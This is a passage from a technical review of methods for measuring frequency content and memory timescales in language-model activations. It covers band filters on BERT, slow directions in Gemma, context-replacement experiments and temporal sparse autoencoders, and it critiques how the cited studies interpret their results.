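A filter keeps some frequencies and removes others. The analyst transforms the series into frequency components, sets the unwanted ones to zero, and transforms back. A low-pass filter keeps the slow components, which smooths the series. A high-pass filter keeps the fast ones, and a band-pass filter keeps a range in between.

Simple arithmetic can have a similar filtering effect. Averaging each value with the previous token's value removes an alternation with a period of two tokens but keeps 95% of the amplitude of a wave with a period of ten tokens. Subtracting the previous value instead doubles the amplitude of the alternation and reduces that of the ten-token wave to 62%.

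A narrow band-pass filter makes any noise look like a wave, so a plot of filtered activations is not evidence of rhythm. Setting frequency components abruptly to zero also causes ripples around sudden changes in the signal, and a more gradual cut-off reduces these ripples.

A filter applied to the whole text computes the new value at token 50 partly from the value at token 300, which a left-to-right model has not processed by token 50. A classifier trained on the filtered values might then detect a topic before the model has processed the tokens that reveal it. A running average over past tokens avoids this but responds late to changes.

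### Which tasks each band serves

*Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) is the best-known study that applies filters to a language model. It uses BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words and reads text in both directions, so using future tokens is not a problem. The paper applies the discrete cosine transform along the text to each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's output vectors, which it calls neurons. This transform is related to the Fourier transform, but it uses only cosines and avoids the artificial jump between the end of a text and its beginning.

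They divided the frequencies into five bands and trained a simple classifier on each token's filtered vector. The classifier predicted the token's part of speech, the kind of utterance it belonged to in a telephone conversation (such as an apology or a hedge), or the topic of the newsgroup post it came from.

The periods that Tamkin and colleagues give for these bands are too short. By their formula, component k of an N-token text has a period of 2N/k tokens, so component 8 of a 512-token text has a period of 128 tokens, not the 32 they give. The table shows both the published and the corrected periods.

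| Band | Components (of 512) | Period as printed, in tokens | Period by the formula, in tokens | Task it served best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | None |
| Mid | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Type of utterance |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | None |
| Low | 0–1 | 256 or more | 1,024, plus the constant average | Topic |

The correction matters for the labels "word", "clause" and "sentence" that Tamkin and colleagues attach to the bands. The high band covers all changes within about eight tokens, including short phrases. The middle band covers waves longer than most sentences, though a unit stays high or low for only half a wave, which is 16 to 57 tokens.

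For topic, the low band did much better than the unfiltered vectors. For utterance type, the best band did about as well as the unfiltered vectors, and for part of speech even the best band did worse. *Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) reproduced the topic and part-of-speech results. On topic, the low band reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 41.3% without a filter. On part of speech, the best band reached 90.7%, compared with 95.8%.

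The low band keeps only the average over the text and a single half-cycle, so filtering gives the classifier at each token a summary of the whole post. Without the filter, the classifier gets only that token's vector, even if the token is a comma. The topic label is the same at every token, so averaging the evidence would help even if no unit had slow dynamics. The gain from filtering therefore doesn't show that BERT stores the topic in a slow wave. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues note that simple averages work well on such tasks. Filtering the input embeddings in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from pooling the words alone.

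Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also replaced the fixed bands with a filter that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency. It reached 72.1% on topic and 95.9% on part of speech, and the part-of-speech filter kept a surprising amount of slow variation. They then trained such filters on a multilingual BERT for seven tasks in six languages:

| Task | Unfiltered accuracy | With learned filter |
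|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Named entities | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Question answering | 62.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentiment | 57.4% | 64.3% |
| Topic | 27.1% | 37.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 44.1% | 56.3% |

The filters for a given task overlapped by 94 to 98% across languages. Much of this consistency probably comes from the tasks. The last four have one label for a whole input, which favours averaging in any language, while in the first three the labels change from word to word.

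### Training a model with fixed bands

Tamkin and colleagues also built the bands into BERT with a "prism layer", which divides the model's 768 output units into five groups and passes each group through its own band filter. Units in the low-frequency group can therefore change only slowly along the text. They trained both this model and an ordinary BERT for 50,000 further steps on Wikipedia articles to predict hidden words.

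| Task | BERT | BERT with prism layer |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Type of utterance | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The groups specialised as intended. The low group alone gave 45.1% on topic and 16.8% on part of speech, while the high group gave 5.3% and 84.1%. The modified model was also better at filling in a gap of 100 consecutive hidden tokens, which required using distant context. Adding a prism layer after every BERT layer gave 45.2% on topic and was less effective than adding one at the end.

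This is stronger evidence than filtering a finished model, because the network had to perform its own prediction task with slow and fast units. It shows that a network can work with this division, but not that ordinary models develop it. The layer also can't be used directly in a model that generates text from left to right, because its filters use later tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis, a newer method, does suit such models. It separates a slow part of the hidden state from a fast one by predicting each state from earlier ones.

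### How the spectrum changes with depth

In *Fourier Transformer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the spectra of activations in RoBERTa-base, a retrained version of BERT, on Wikipedia text. They transformed each coordinate along the token sequence and averaged the amplitudes over all coordinates and texts. The spectrum of the embeddings was nearly flat except for several spikes at low frequencies. In deeper layers, the energy moved towards low frequencies and the spikes smoothed out, leaving a long tail at high frequencies.

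A nearly flat spectrum at the input means that neighbouring words have mostly unrelated embeddings. The later shift means that hidden states become more similar to their neighbours, as He and colleagues conclude. Untrained attention also smooths a series, so the right comparison would be the same plot for an untrained RoBERTa, ideally with rescaled coordinates in both models.

He and colleagues used the observation to make models faster by inserting filters between layers that discard the highest frequencies and shorten the sequence. BART, a related model that also generates text, still did comparatively well after fine-tuning with up to 70% of the frequency components removed. The high-frequency components are therefore partly redundant for the tasks tested. But the design also adds the outputs of earlier, less compressed layers back in before the model generates text, so fine detail may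 bypass the filters.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and both read text in two directions. Neither the task bands nor the shift with depth seems to have been directly replicated in a current text-generating model. The closest work is *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* by Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama-3.2-3B comma-separated sequences of three-digit numbers, ranging from constant to repeating to chaotic. As the context grew, more complex sequences produced hidden states with more high-frequency energy. The broad pattern also held in other Llama models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

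But frequency means something different in that study. Bao and colleagues link tokens by the attention weights between them, and "high frequency" means that strongly linked tokens have very different hidden states, however far apart they are in the text. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the RoBERTa spectra.

### Other explanations for a spectral feature

Slopes and peaks in a spectrum can come from the text. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, computed spectra from text alone, without using activations. They replaced each word with its part of speech and tracked a series that is 1 at proper nouns and 0 elsewhere. In human-written text, the correlation between two positions fell slowly, roughly as the distance to the power −0.2. In theory, such a decay gives a spectrum that rises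 towards low frequencies as about 1/f^0.8. A unit that only detected proper nouns would therefore have a sloping spectrum with no characteristic timescale.

*WavePhaseNet* (2026) states that the spectrum of embeddings falls as 1/f^α, with α between 1.1 and 1.4, and assigns low frequencies to the overall context and high frequencies to local wording. The slope alone is weak evidence for such interpretations, because any series that inherits the text's correlations would have much the same slope. A better test would be to check, frequency by frequency, whether the activations have more low-frequency power than the input embeddings of the same text.

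Repetition in a text produces peaks in its frequency spectrum. Nakaishi and colleagues generated text with Pythia, a family of small open models, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 1.4, the spectrum had only a peak at frequency zero. At 1, where the text was close to human text, it also had small peaks that barely grew with the length of the text. At 0.6, it had many peaks that grew with length, because the model repeated itself. One text repeated a phrase about the number of schools in the United States. The phrase contains nine tagged units, and the spectrum had peaks at multiples of 1/9. Other texts had peaks at multiples of 1/12 and 1/18. The pattern held in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages.

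Lists, tables and code can do the same in human text. Numbers and commas alternate in the number sequences that Bao and colleagues used, so any unit that distinguishes them has a spectral peak at 0.5 cycles per token. If the numbers repeat every four entries, the tokens repeat every eight, and further peaks can appear at multiples of 1/8 cycles per token.

Harmonics of this kind also complicate frequency tagging, the brain method that transfers most directly to the token axis. Experimenters play syllables at a steady rate, say four per second, arranged so that two make a phrase and four make a sentence. Brain activity then has peaks at the phrase and sentence rates, although the sound itself need not mark them. In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, long runs of four-word sentences such as "top chefs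 cook steak". They took one value per word from each neuron in the feedforward networks and looked for peaks at 1/4 and 1/2 cycles per word. They called neurons with a peak at 1/4 sentence neurons and those with a peak at 1/2 phrase neurons. In the layers where they were most common, these neurons made up to 27% of the total in Gemma and 4.5% in Llama 3.1.

Word classes alone could produce these peaks. In sentences of this form, the verb is always the third word. A neuron that responds to every verb gives a repeating 0, 0, 1, 0, which has peaks at both 1/4 and 1/2. A neuron that responds to every noun gives a repeating 0, 1, 0, 1, which peaks only at 1/2. The first would count as a sentence and phrase neuron and the second as a phrase neuron, though neither represents a phrase or a sentence.

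To check whether their results reflected syntax or just the regular positions of word classes, An and colleagues compared them with results from sentences whose words they had shuffled. But shuffling removes both the syntax and the regular positions, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A better comparison would keep every sentence four words long while varying its structure, so that sentence boundaries still recur regularly but verbs and nouns do not.

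The same study found four peaks with more natural sentences of eight or nine words. At the study's rate of four words per second, the nine-word peaks fell at 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 hertz. An and colleagues link these to whole clauses, half-sentence "breath groups", three-unit phrases and rapid alternations, respectively. The frequencies equal 1/9, 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9 cycles per word, and the eight-word peaks fell at 1/8, 2/8, 3/8 and 4/8. Anything that recurs once per sentence, such as a response to the last word, would produce peaks at the same frequencies. An and colleagues mention harmonics as a contributor, but the peaks alone are not evidence that breath groups also contribute.

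Layers with many sentence neurons also had many phrase neurons, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99 in the six models. In the human recordings, the two were not significantly correlated across brain regions. An and colleagues infer that models process both levels together, but a single repeating cycle that produces both peaks would also explain the correlation in the models.

A peak can also appear when the network has learned nothing useful from the pattern. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows this with the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, ordered by value rather than by token position. Their spectrum has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, but so does the spectrum of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a classifier using the LSTM's embeddings did no better than chance.

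### Position encodings and token lengths

Many models add waves to their input. The original transformer adds sines and cosines of position to the token embeddings. The fastest have a period of 2π, or about 6.3 tokens, so they produce a peak near 0.16 cycles per token in any text. RoBERTa instead adds a learned vector for each position. These vectors are the same in every text, so averaging power over texts does not remove them, and they may have contributed to the low-frequency spikes that He and colleagues found. Subtracting the average hidden state at each position before computing the spectrum would remove this contribution.

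Rotary encoding, which most recent open models use, adds nothing to the hidden state. It rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with position. Chachamovits (2026), in *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention*, writes the resulting match between a query at position m and a key at position n as

score = Σ |q_j| |k_j| cos(α_j − β_j + (m − n)θ_j)

where q_j and k_j are the jth pairs of coordinates, α_j and β_j are their angles before rotation, and θ_j is the rotation per token. The formula omits a constant scaling factor. If a head keeps attending to one earlier token, its score can rise and fall as the distance grows, and this could create a rhythm in the head's output. But the content changes the sizes and angles at every token, and the head then weighs each score against all the others. As Chachamovits points out, attention is therefore not a fixed filter with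 a frequency response that one could read off the θ_j.

An analyst can test for such an effect by changing all the θ_j by a few per cent while keeping the text the same. The period of a rhythm should change accordingly only if the rhythm comes from the rotation rather than the text. A large change would damage the model, so the analyst should check that its predictions remain good.

The rotation frequencies describe how attention depends on distance, and they are separate from the frequencies in a recorded series. Chachamovits cites work on Google's Gemma that found heads using fast rotations to attend to particular positions and suggested that slow rotations carry meaning. But a head with slow rotations can still produce an output that changes at every token.

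Chachamovits considers it plausible that slow components of a hidden-state series reflect broad context and fast ones local changes, but calls these interpretations "hypotheses, not consequences of the existence of the transform". The paper contains no experiments. *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (Chachamovits, 2026), a related follow-up, tested whether the angles of hidden states in chosen pairs of directions help to predict when a model will give a wrong answer under misleading advice. Across 1,136 cases with Qwen2.5-3B, adding these features raised the chance of ranking a failure above a success from 79.9% to 80.0%, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. None of 15 later variants passed its test either. These features are not token-axis spectra, but the results are a reason not to assume that describing hidden states as waves improves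 prediction.

Uneven token lengths mostly blur peaks. If the items in a list average 12 tokens and vary independently with a standard deviation of one token, then after 36 items the list is typically six tokens, or half a cycle, out of step with a regular 12-token wave. The harmonic at period 6 is half a cycle out after only nine items, so it fades sooner. Regular splitting can instead create a rhythm. If a tokenizer divided nearly every word of a language into a stem and an ending, many units would alternate with a period of two tokens. Repeating the analysis with one value per word would remove that alternation and sharpen any rhythm that follows the words.

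### Why bands in hertz do not carry over

EEG researchers divide the spectrum into named bands, such as theta (about 4 to 8 hertz) and alpha (about 8 to 13 hertz). These frequencies have a physical meaning because cells and synapses take time to respond and signals take time to travel between brain areas. A token has no inherent duration, so a frequency in cycles per token does not correspond to a particular EEG band. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, a rhythm of 0.1 cycles per token occurs at 5 hertz, in the theta band. On a chip that generates tokens twice as fast, the same rhythm occurs at 10 hertz, in the alpha band, even though the activations are identical.

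An and colleagues write that they "artificially defined" their rate of four words per second to match the brain experiment. If they had chosen eight, the same data would have shown the phrase peak at 4 hertz instead of 2. Hertz are meaningful when the words have real onset times, as in a speech recording, and the analyst places each activation at the moment its word was spoken. Even then, the frequency depends on the pace of the speech, so a slower speaker would lower it without changing anything in the model.

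## How long information persists across tokens

A spectrum shows how quickly a unit's activation varies, but not how long information lasts. To find that out, an analyst can measure how long the activation resembles its own earlier values, how long it depends on earlier words, or how much of it earlier activations can predict. These measures can differ a lot, because an activation can stay steady without any memory when the text is steady, and it can depend on a distant word without resembling its own earlier values.

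### Autocorrelation and timescales

The simplest measure is the correlation of a series with a copy of itself shifted by k tokens. If m is the mean of the series x(t), the autocorrelation at lag k is

r(k) = average of (x(t) − m)(x(t+k) − m), divided by the average of (x(t) − m)²

The timescale is the first lag at which the autocorrelation r(k) falls below a threshold, often 1/e (about 0.37). For a first-order autoregressive series with ρ = 0.9, this gives 10 tokens. A threshold of 0.5 would give 7 tokens and one of 0.1 would give 22, so timescales from different studies are comparable only if the thresholds match.

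A unit with a short timescale can still carry information across many tokens. Suppose 80% of a unit's variance is independent noise at each token and 20% comes from a slow component with ρ = 0.99. The autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.198, already below the threshold, so the timescale is one token. But the autocorrelation is still 0.12 at lag 50, and this slow decay is visible when the whole curve is plotted.

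The measured timescale also depends on which mean the analyst subtracts. Suppose the formality projection from earlier, which averages 4 in every contract and 1 in every chat log, fluctuates independently from token to token around those levels with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst subtracts each text's own mean, only the fluctuations remain, so the result measures how long changes within a text last, which here is one token. If the analyst subtracts the mean over all texts, the result also includes what stays constant throughout each text, and with equal numbers of contracts and chat logs the autocorrelation is 0.69 at every nonzero lag.

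### Searching for the slowest directions

Since a slow signal may be spread over many coordinates, an analyst can search for the directions in which hidden states change most slowly. Let C₀ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and C_k the matrix of covariances between coordinates at one token and coordinates k tokens later, averaged with its transpose to make it symmetric. The projection onto a direction w has variance wᵀC₀w and autocorrelation wᵀC_k w / wᵀC₀w at lag k. The directions that maximise this ratio solve

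C_k w = λ C₀ w

This is called a generalised eigenproblem, and each λ is the autocorrelation of its direction. Summing the matrices for several lags favours signals that last longer. Neuroscientists use a closely related method called slow feature analysis.

PCA can miss such signals because it uses only variance. Suppose a slow signal with ρ = 0.95 makes up 1% of the variance of each of 100 principal components, all scaled to unit variance. Each component has a lag-one autocorrelation of only 0.0095 and looks like noise. But principal components are uncorrelated at the same token, so the noise must be slightly negatively correlated across these 100 components to offset the signal they share. Adding the components together cancels the noise exactly, leaving only the slow signal. The sum has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, and 99% of that comes from correlations between different components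 one token apart.

The search can also find slow directions in data that has none. In pure noise with 2,304 coordinates and 10,000 tokens, the best direction would have a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.64 in the data used to find it. With four million tokens, this falls to about 0.03. Real hidden states require even more tokens because neighbouring states are not independent. The analyst should therefore measure the timescales on documents not used in the search.

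### A slow subspace in Gemma

A preliminary experiment from 2026 applied this search to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. It used 4,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each to find directions and another 1,000 to measure them. The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for the 256 slow directions, compared with one token for the first 256 principal components and one token for 512 random directions. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total timescale above the random median.

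The experimenter then drew random directions from the space spanned by those 31 to see whether slowness was confined to a few special ones.

| Source of the directions | Median timescale, in tokens |
|---|---|
| The slowest direction alone | 492 |
| Span of the 3 slowest | 201 |
| Span of the 8 slowest | 87 |
| Span of all 31 | 25 |
| Span of the 17th to 31st slowest | 14 |
| Span of the first 31 principal components | 1.5 |
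| Full space | 1 |

All 512 directions drawn from the slow subspace had longer timescales than 95% of random directions in the full space, compared with only half of those drawn from the first 31 principal components. The longest timescales are the least certain, since 492 tokens is nearly half a document. A gradual drift with position, common to all texts, could produce a timescale that long. Subtracting the average hidden state at each position before the search would test whether it does.

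Removing the slow directions from the hidden states almost eliminated the persistence of other slow directions, which the experimenter had found in separate documents. Removing the first 256 principal components had an equally large effect, even though each component is fast and together they contain only about half of the slow subspace. Removing 256 random directions had little effect. The example of the 100 components explains why removing the principal components matters so much. The slow signal emerges only when the noise cancels across all 100, so removing half of them lowers the autocorrelation of the best remaining combination from 0.95 to 0.475, and removing 90 lowers it to 0.095.

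The experimenter took the collapse as evidence that the slow subspace holds nearly all the persistent information, but did not search again after removing the slow directions. The test directions came from the same search on similar documents, so they probably resembled the ones removed. To support the conclusion, the experimenter would need to solve the eigenproblem again in the remaining space and see whether other slow combinations exist there.

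Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the 90th-percentile timescale of the slow directions from 17 tokens to one, so the slowness depends on the order of the words as well as which words a document contains. But shuffling also breaks up local clusters of vocabulary, such as a product list followed by a privacy notice. Before shuffling, even a unit that responded only to individual words would change slowly across a document with such clusters. The experimenter plans to shuffle whole sentences instead. Searching for slow directions in the input embeddings would be another useful comparison.

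The slow directions mostly tracked register, subject area, formatting, website templates and web-scraping artifacts. A typical direction in the slow subspace had at least one long run of high values in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for the first 31 principal components. However, slow directions have long runs almost by definition, so this count adds little information beyond the timescales. The slow directions were also closer to the outputs of attention than random directions were, but this does not show that attention maintains them.

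The experiment does not show whether these directions carry a value that the model holds steady or one that it keeps updating. A legal register can stay the same for a whole page, while a count of unclosed brackets changes throughout the code, and both can have long autocorrelations. The experimenter proposes using texts with a labelled running quantity, such as multi-step proofs, and checking whether the projection follows that quantity or stays at one level per document. The timescales in the table come from series with each document's mean subtracted, which removes any value that stays constant throughout a document, so even the web text must have contained some change within documents.

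### Replacing the earlier context

Autocorrelation reflects both the model's memory and the persistence of the text. A unit that responds only to whether the current word is French has no memory, but its activation changes slowly in a document with long French passages. To isolate memory, an analyst can keep the current words the same and change what came before them. Any difference in the activation must then come from the earlier context.

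Suppose that, in the toy recurrent network described earlier, which halves its old state and adds the new input, one context leaves a state of 8 and another leaves a state of 4. If both runs then receive the same words, the difference between their states shrinks from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5, whatever those words are. The decay rate here is a property of the network's update rule.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, adapted a procedure from brain research. When two groups of people hear different openings to the same story, their brain activity takes longer to converge in higher regions of the cortex. The researchers studied a word-predicting LSTM with two layers of 650 units. In 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and", they replaced the part before the conjunction with 30 random passages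 from the novel. For each unit, they averaged the absolute difference in activation between the original and altered versions, then measured how many words it took to fall by half.

The second layer kept its differences for longer than the first. Of the 635 second-layer units whose timescales could be fitted, about 70% had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. Some slow units still differed after 20 words. Two units that earlier research had linked to singular and plural subjects had timescales of about three words, and one linked to sentence structure had a timescale of about seven. The timescales correlated at 0.82 with those from Wikipedia text and at 0.83 with those from sentences split after the 15th word rather than at the conjunction.

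In one variation of the experiment, a full stop separated the old and new words, and most timescales dropped to nearly zero, so the network largely cleared its context at the end of a sentence. In another, Chien and colleagues shuffled the words of the original context instead of replacing them, and most units had about the same timescales as before. These units seem to have retained information that depends on word order, because a unit that kept only a record of the words would show little initial difference between the original and shuffled contexts. The paper instead concludes that the presence of individual words largely determines the context representation. The half-life alone isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, because it measures how fast a difference disappears, not how large it was. Comparing the initial differences under shuffling and replacement would be a more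 direct test.

### What happens when the slow units are removed

Chien and colleagues also examined how the slow units connect to the rest of the LSTM. Units with longer timescales tended to have more strong connections to the gates that control what other units keep and discard, with a correlation of 0.31. The researchers identified a core of nine densely interconnected units, many of them slow, which they called "controllers". They also identified ten other slow units with connection patterns close to the network's average, which they called "integrators".

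They then removed each group and measured the change in the probability of the correct next word, using the removal of the same number of random units as a baseline. Removing the controllers did much more harm than the baseline overall, with a Cohen's d of 4.85. This statistic divides the difference by the variation between batches of text, so the high value shows that the harm was very consistent but not how much probability was lost. Removing the integrators did less harm than the baseline overall. At the last word of a sentence, however, removing the integrators did slightly more harm than the baseline (d = 0.34), and removing the controllers did less.

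The pattern fits the idea that integrators collect context for use late in a sentence, but the supporting effect is small. Chien and colleagues chose the controllers by their connections, so the controllers' importance may come from having many connections rather than from being slow. Comparing them with equally connected fast units would separate the two explanations.

The scarcity of slow units seems more general than their division into controllers and integrators. A smaller LSTM and a GRU, another kind of recurrent network, also had few slow units and many fast ones. But the slow units in these two networks did not have more strong connections than other units, and the GRU and a character-level LSTM had no clear integrators. The GRU is a weak comparison because it predicted text much worse than the main LSTM.

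### Integration windows in transformers

A recurrent network has to carry information about earlier tokens in its state from one token to the next. A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the information can disappear from a unit's activation and return when a later word makes it relevant. If a story names a character once and asks for the name 300 tokens later, a unit's activation may depend on the name at the question but at almost no token in between. The unit's autocorrelation could then be short even though it uses information from 300 tokens earlier.

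Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, measured this dependence in GPT-2 by swapping one word at a time. They took 600-word passages without punctuation and replaced a word with another that was likely in the same place. They then recorded how much each unit's activation changed at every later position. If a(t) is the original activation and a*(t) is the activation after a swap at position k, the unit's integration window is

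θ(Δ) = average of |a(k + Δ) − a*(k + Δ)| over passages and swaps

They divided θ(Δ) by its value at the swapped word itself, θ(0). Of the curves they tried, the best fit was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

θ(Δ)/θ(0) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The exponential part fades within a few words, while the power law has a long tail. From early to late layers, the power law's median share c rose from 0.11 to 0.27, and both parts decayed more slowly. With typical values for early layers (c = 0.11, a = 1 and b = 4.4), a swapped word keeps 1% of its initial effect after 10 words and 0.1% after 100. With typical values for later layers (c = 0.27, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7), it keeps 8% after 10 words and 2.7% after 100.

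No single timescale describes the later curve well. When a is below 1, the total effect of all earlier words keeps growing with the length of the text. In the last layer of GPT-2, the power law contributed 20 times as much to this total as the exponential, although c was well under one half. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found similar lengthening in LLaMA, mainly through a shift towards the power law. RoBERTa, which uses context from both directions, had windows that extended equally far before and after each word.

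In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat apart from a peak at the swapped word. This fits the way an untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly. The decay therefore depends on training, which makes GPT-2 favour recent words.

An average window does not distinguish constant weak influence from rare strong influence. If swapping a word always changes an activation 100 words later by 0.01, the average change at that distance is 0.01. The average is also 0.01 if the swap changes the activation by 1 in one case out of a hundred and has no effect in the rest. Retrieving a name would produce the second pattern. Plotting the distribution of changes at each distance, as well as their average, would distinguish the two.

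### Whether memory stops at sentence boundaries

Skrill and Norman-Haignere also tested whether the windows follow sentence structure. They joined five 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters and compared word swaps at equal distances on either side of a boundary. Only distance mattered in early layers, but in later layers a word's influence dropped where a new sentence began. The median of their boundary measure rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The effect also appeared in LLaMA and RoBERTa, with sentences of 8 and 36 words, and with noun phrases. It was weaker in ordinary paragraphs than in unrelated sentences, so part of it probably comes from the change of subject. Paragraph boundaries had no greater effect than sentence boundaries, although the ChatGPT-written paragraphs did not always change topic.

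A later study of the models' predictions gave a different result for unpunctuated text. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 words of context and recorded their next-word predictions. They then deleted, shuffled or randomly replaced all but the last 1 to 20 words and compared the new predictions with the originals. The difference fell roughly as a power law as they kept more words intact, with a sharp drop when the intact words first extended past the start of the sentence. This drop nearly disappeared when they removed the last punctuation mark. Replacing nouns and verbs to make the sentences meaningless weakened the drop but did not remove it.

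The two studies measured different things, so both results can hold. A boundary without punctuation may change many hidden units but have little effect on next-word prediction. Liu and Ding also used natural articles, where neighbouring sentences are related, and Skrill and Norman-Haignere found weaker effects in such text. The drop could also have occurred because, once the intact words include a full stop, the model knows where the current sentence began, which helps prediction even if the model still uses earlier sentences. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for a barrier to memory than the word "gated" in the title suggests. The evidence that the LSTM resets at a written full stop is clearer, because Chien and colleagues kept the full stop in both conditions and changed only the words before it.

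### Why sparse autoencoders treat tokens as independent

Context replacement shows how long a unit depends on earlier words but not what information it keeps. To identify content, interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The weight on each direction is called a feature, and researchers try to match each feature to a concept. If D is the dictionary and z(t) lists the feature values at token t, training minimises

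Σ ‖x(t) − D z(t)‖² + λ Σ R(z(t))

where x(t) is the hidden state and R is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active features. *Priors in Time* rewrites this as a problem in probability. The squared error corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise in the hidden states, and the penalty corresponds to a prior, a belief about the features before seeing the data:

P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λR(z(1))) × … × exp(−λR(z(T)))

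This prior is a product of separate factors, one per token, so it treats the features at different tokens as independent. A feature with a value of 1 at ten tokens incurs the same penalty whether those tokens form one phrase or are scattered across a page. The prior is also the same at every position, so it doesn't account for growth in the number of active features over the course of a text.

The prior does not make the resulting features independent, because the encoder computes them from hidden states. If neighbouring hidden states are similar, many features will persist anyway. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that standard features have structure over time, and describes the problem more narrowly as a failure to model this structure explicitly. The prior does not make training favour a persistent feature over several short-lived ones that reconstruct the hidden states equally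 well.

### How the statistics change along a text

Against this prior, *Priors in Time* sets its findings on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B that the number of dimensions grows along the text and that autocorrelation depends on position. For the first, it takes M hidden states at the same position in different texts, scales them to length one, and computes the table G of their cosine similarities. The estimated number of dimensions is

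d = (M² − M)/(‖G‖² − M)

where ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the states spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, d is about k.

The formula does not subtract the component that all texts share at a given position, and even a small shared component can change d a lot. Suppose a vector shared by all texts accounts for 10% of the squared length, and the rest spreads evenly over 1,000 other directions. Then d is about 93. If the shared vector's part falls to 5% later in the text, d rises to about 294, although the content still occupies 1,000 directions. The reported growth could therefore come partly from a shrinking positional component. Subtracting the mean at each position would show how much growth remains.

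*Priors in Time* measures autocorrelation as the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and those of earlier tokens. This similarity includes the contribution of any vector common to all tokens, so the values can't be compared directly with Gemma's autocorrelation timescales. The surrogate for this test replaces the similarities at each lag with their average, so at each lag it is constant along the text. It illustrates what a stationary series would look like, but it has no random variation against which to judge the real changes. The surrogate for dimensionality is better in this respect because it shuffles the positions within each real text.

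*Priors in Time* reports that a context of 500 tokens explains up to 80% of the variance of the current hidden state. This percentage measures how much of the current hidden state lies in the space spanned by the earlier ones. The fitted curves for the two models give 71% and 76% at 500 tokens. As a baseline, the paper plots the share that random directions would explain. For 500 random directions, that share is 22% in Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions (500/2,304), and 12% in Llama, which has 4,096.

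Context beats that baseline, but so would hidden states from unrelated texts, because hidden states vary more in some directions than others. If 90% of Gemma's variance lay in 200 dimensions and the rest were spread evenly over the others, 500 hidden states drawn independently from other texts would explain about 86% of it. At 2,304 tokens, the context would normally span the whole space and explain 100% of any vector. A fair test would compare 500 tokens from the same text with 500 from other texts. Shorter windows are more informative, since nine random directions would explain only 0.4% of the variance in Gemma.

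### Splitting activations into predictable and new parts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that *Priors in Time* proposes, applies the assumption of independence to only part of each hidden state. It writes

x(t) ≈ D z_p(t) + D z_n(t)

where z_p(t) is the code for the part predictable from context and z_n(t) is the code for what is new. The method computes z_p(t) with a learned attention layer that uses x(t) as the query and averages information from x(1), …, x(t−1). It then applies an ordinary SAE step to whatever is left:

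z_n(t) = σ(Dᵀ(x(t) − D z_p(t)))

Here σ keeps only the largest values. Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty on z_n(t). The predictable code has no such penalty, so it can use many features at once and stay active for as long as it is useful.

In a simplified example without the dictionary, the past hidden states are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and the current one is (2, 2, 1). The current state matches both past states equally well, so attention averages them to (2, 2, 0). This average is the predictable part, and the remainder, (0, 0, 1), is new. The name "predictable" is slightly misleading because the method uses the current hidden state to choose the weights. The method measures how well past states help reconstruct the current one, not how well they could forecast it.

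The researchers trained the method on a billion hidden states from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed them about as well as standard SAEs, with a normalised error of 0.139 on stories compared with 0.152 for the best SAE. The predictable part made up 74 to 80% of the reconstruction's length, depending on the kind of text, but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 64 to 66%. *Priors in Time* relates the share of length to the 80% from the projection test, but length and variance are different quantities, since a vector that is the same at every token can be long and explain no variance. The split suggests that the predictable part contains much of what the hidden states have in common, along with some information specific to the passage.

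### Tests on stories and ambiguous sentences

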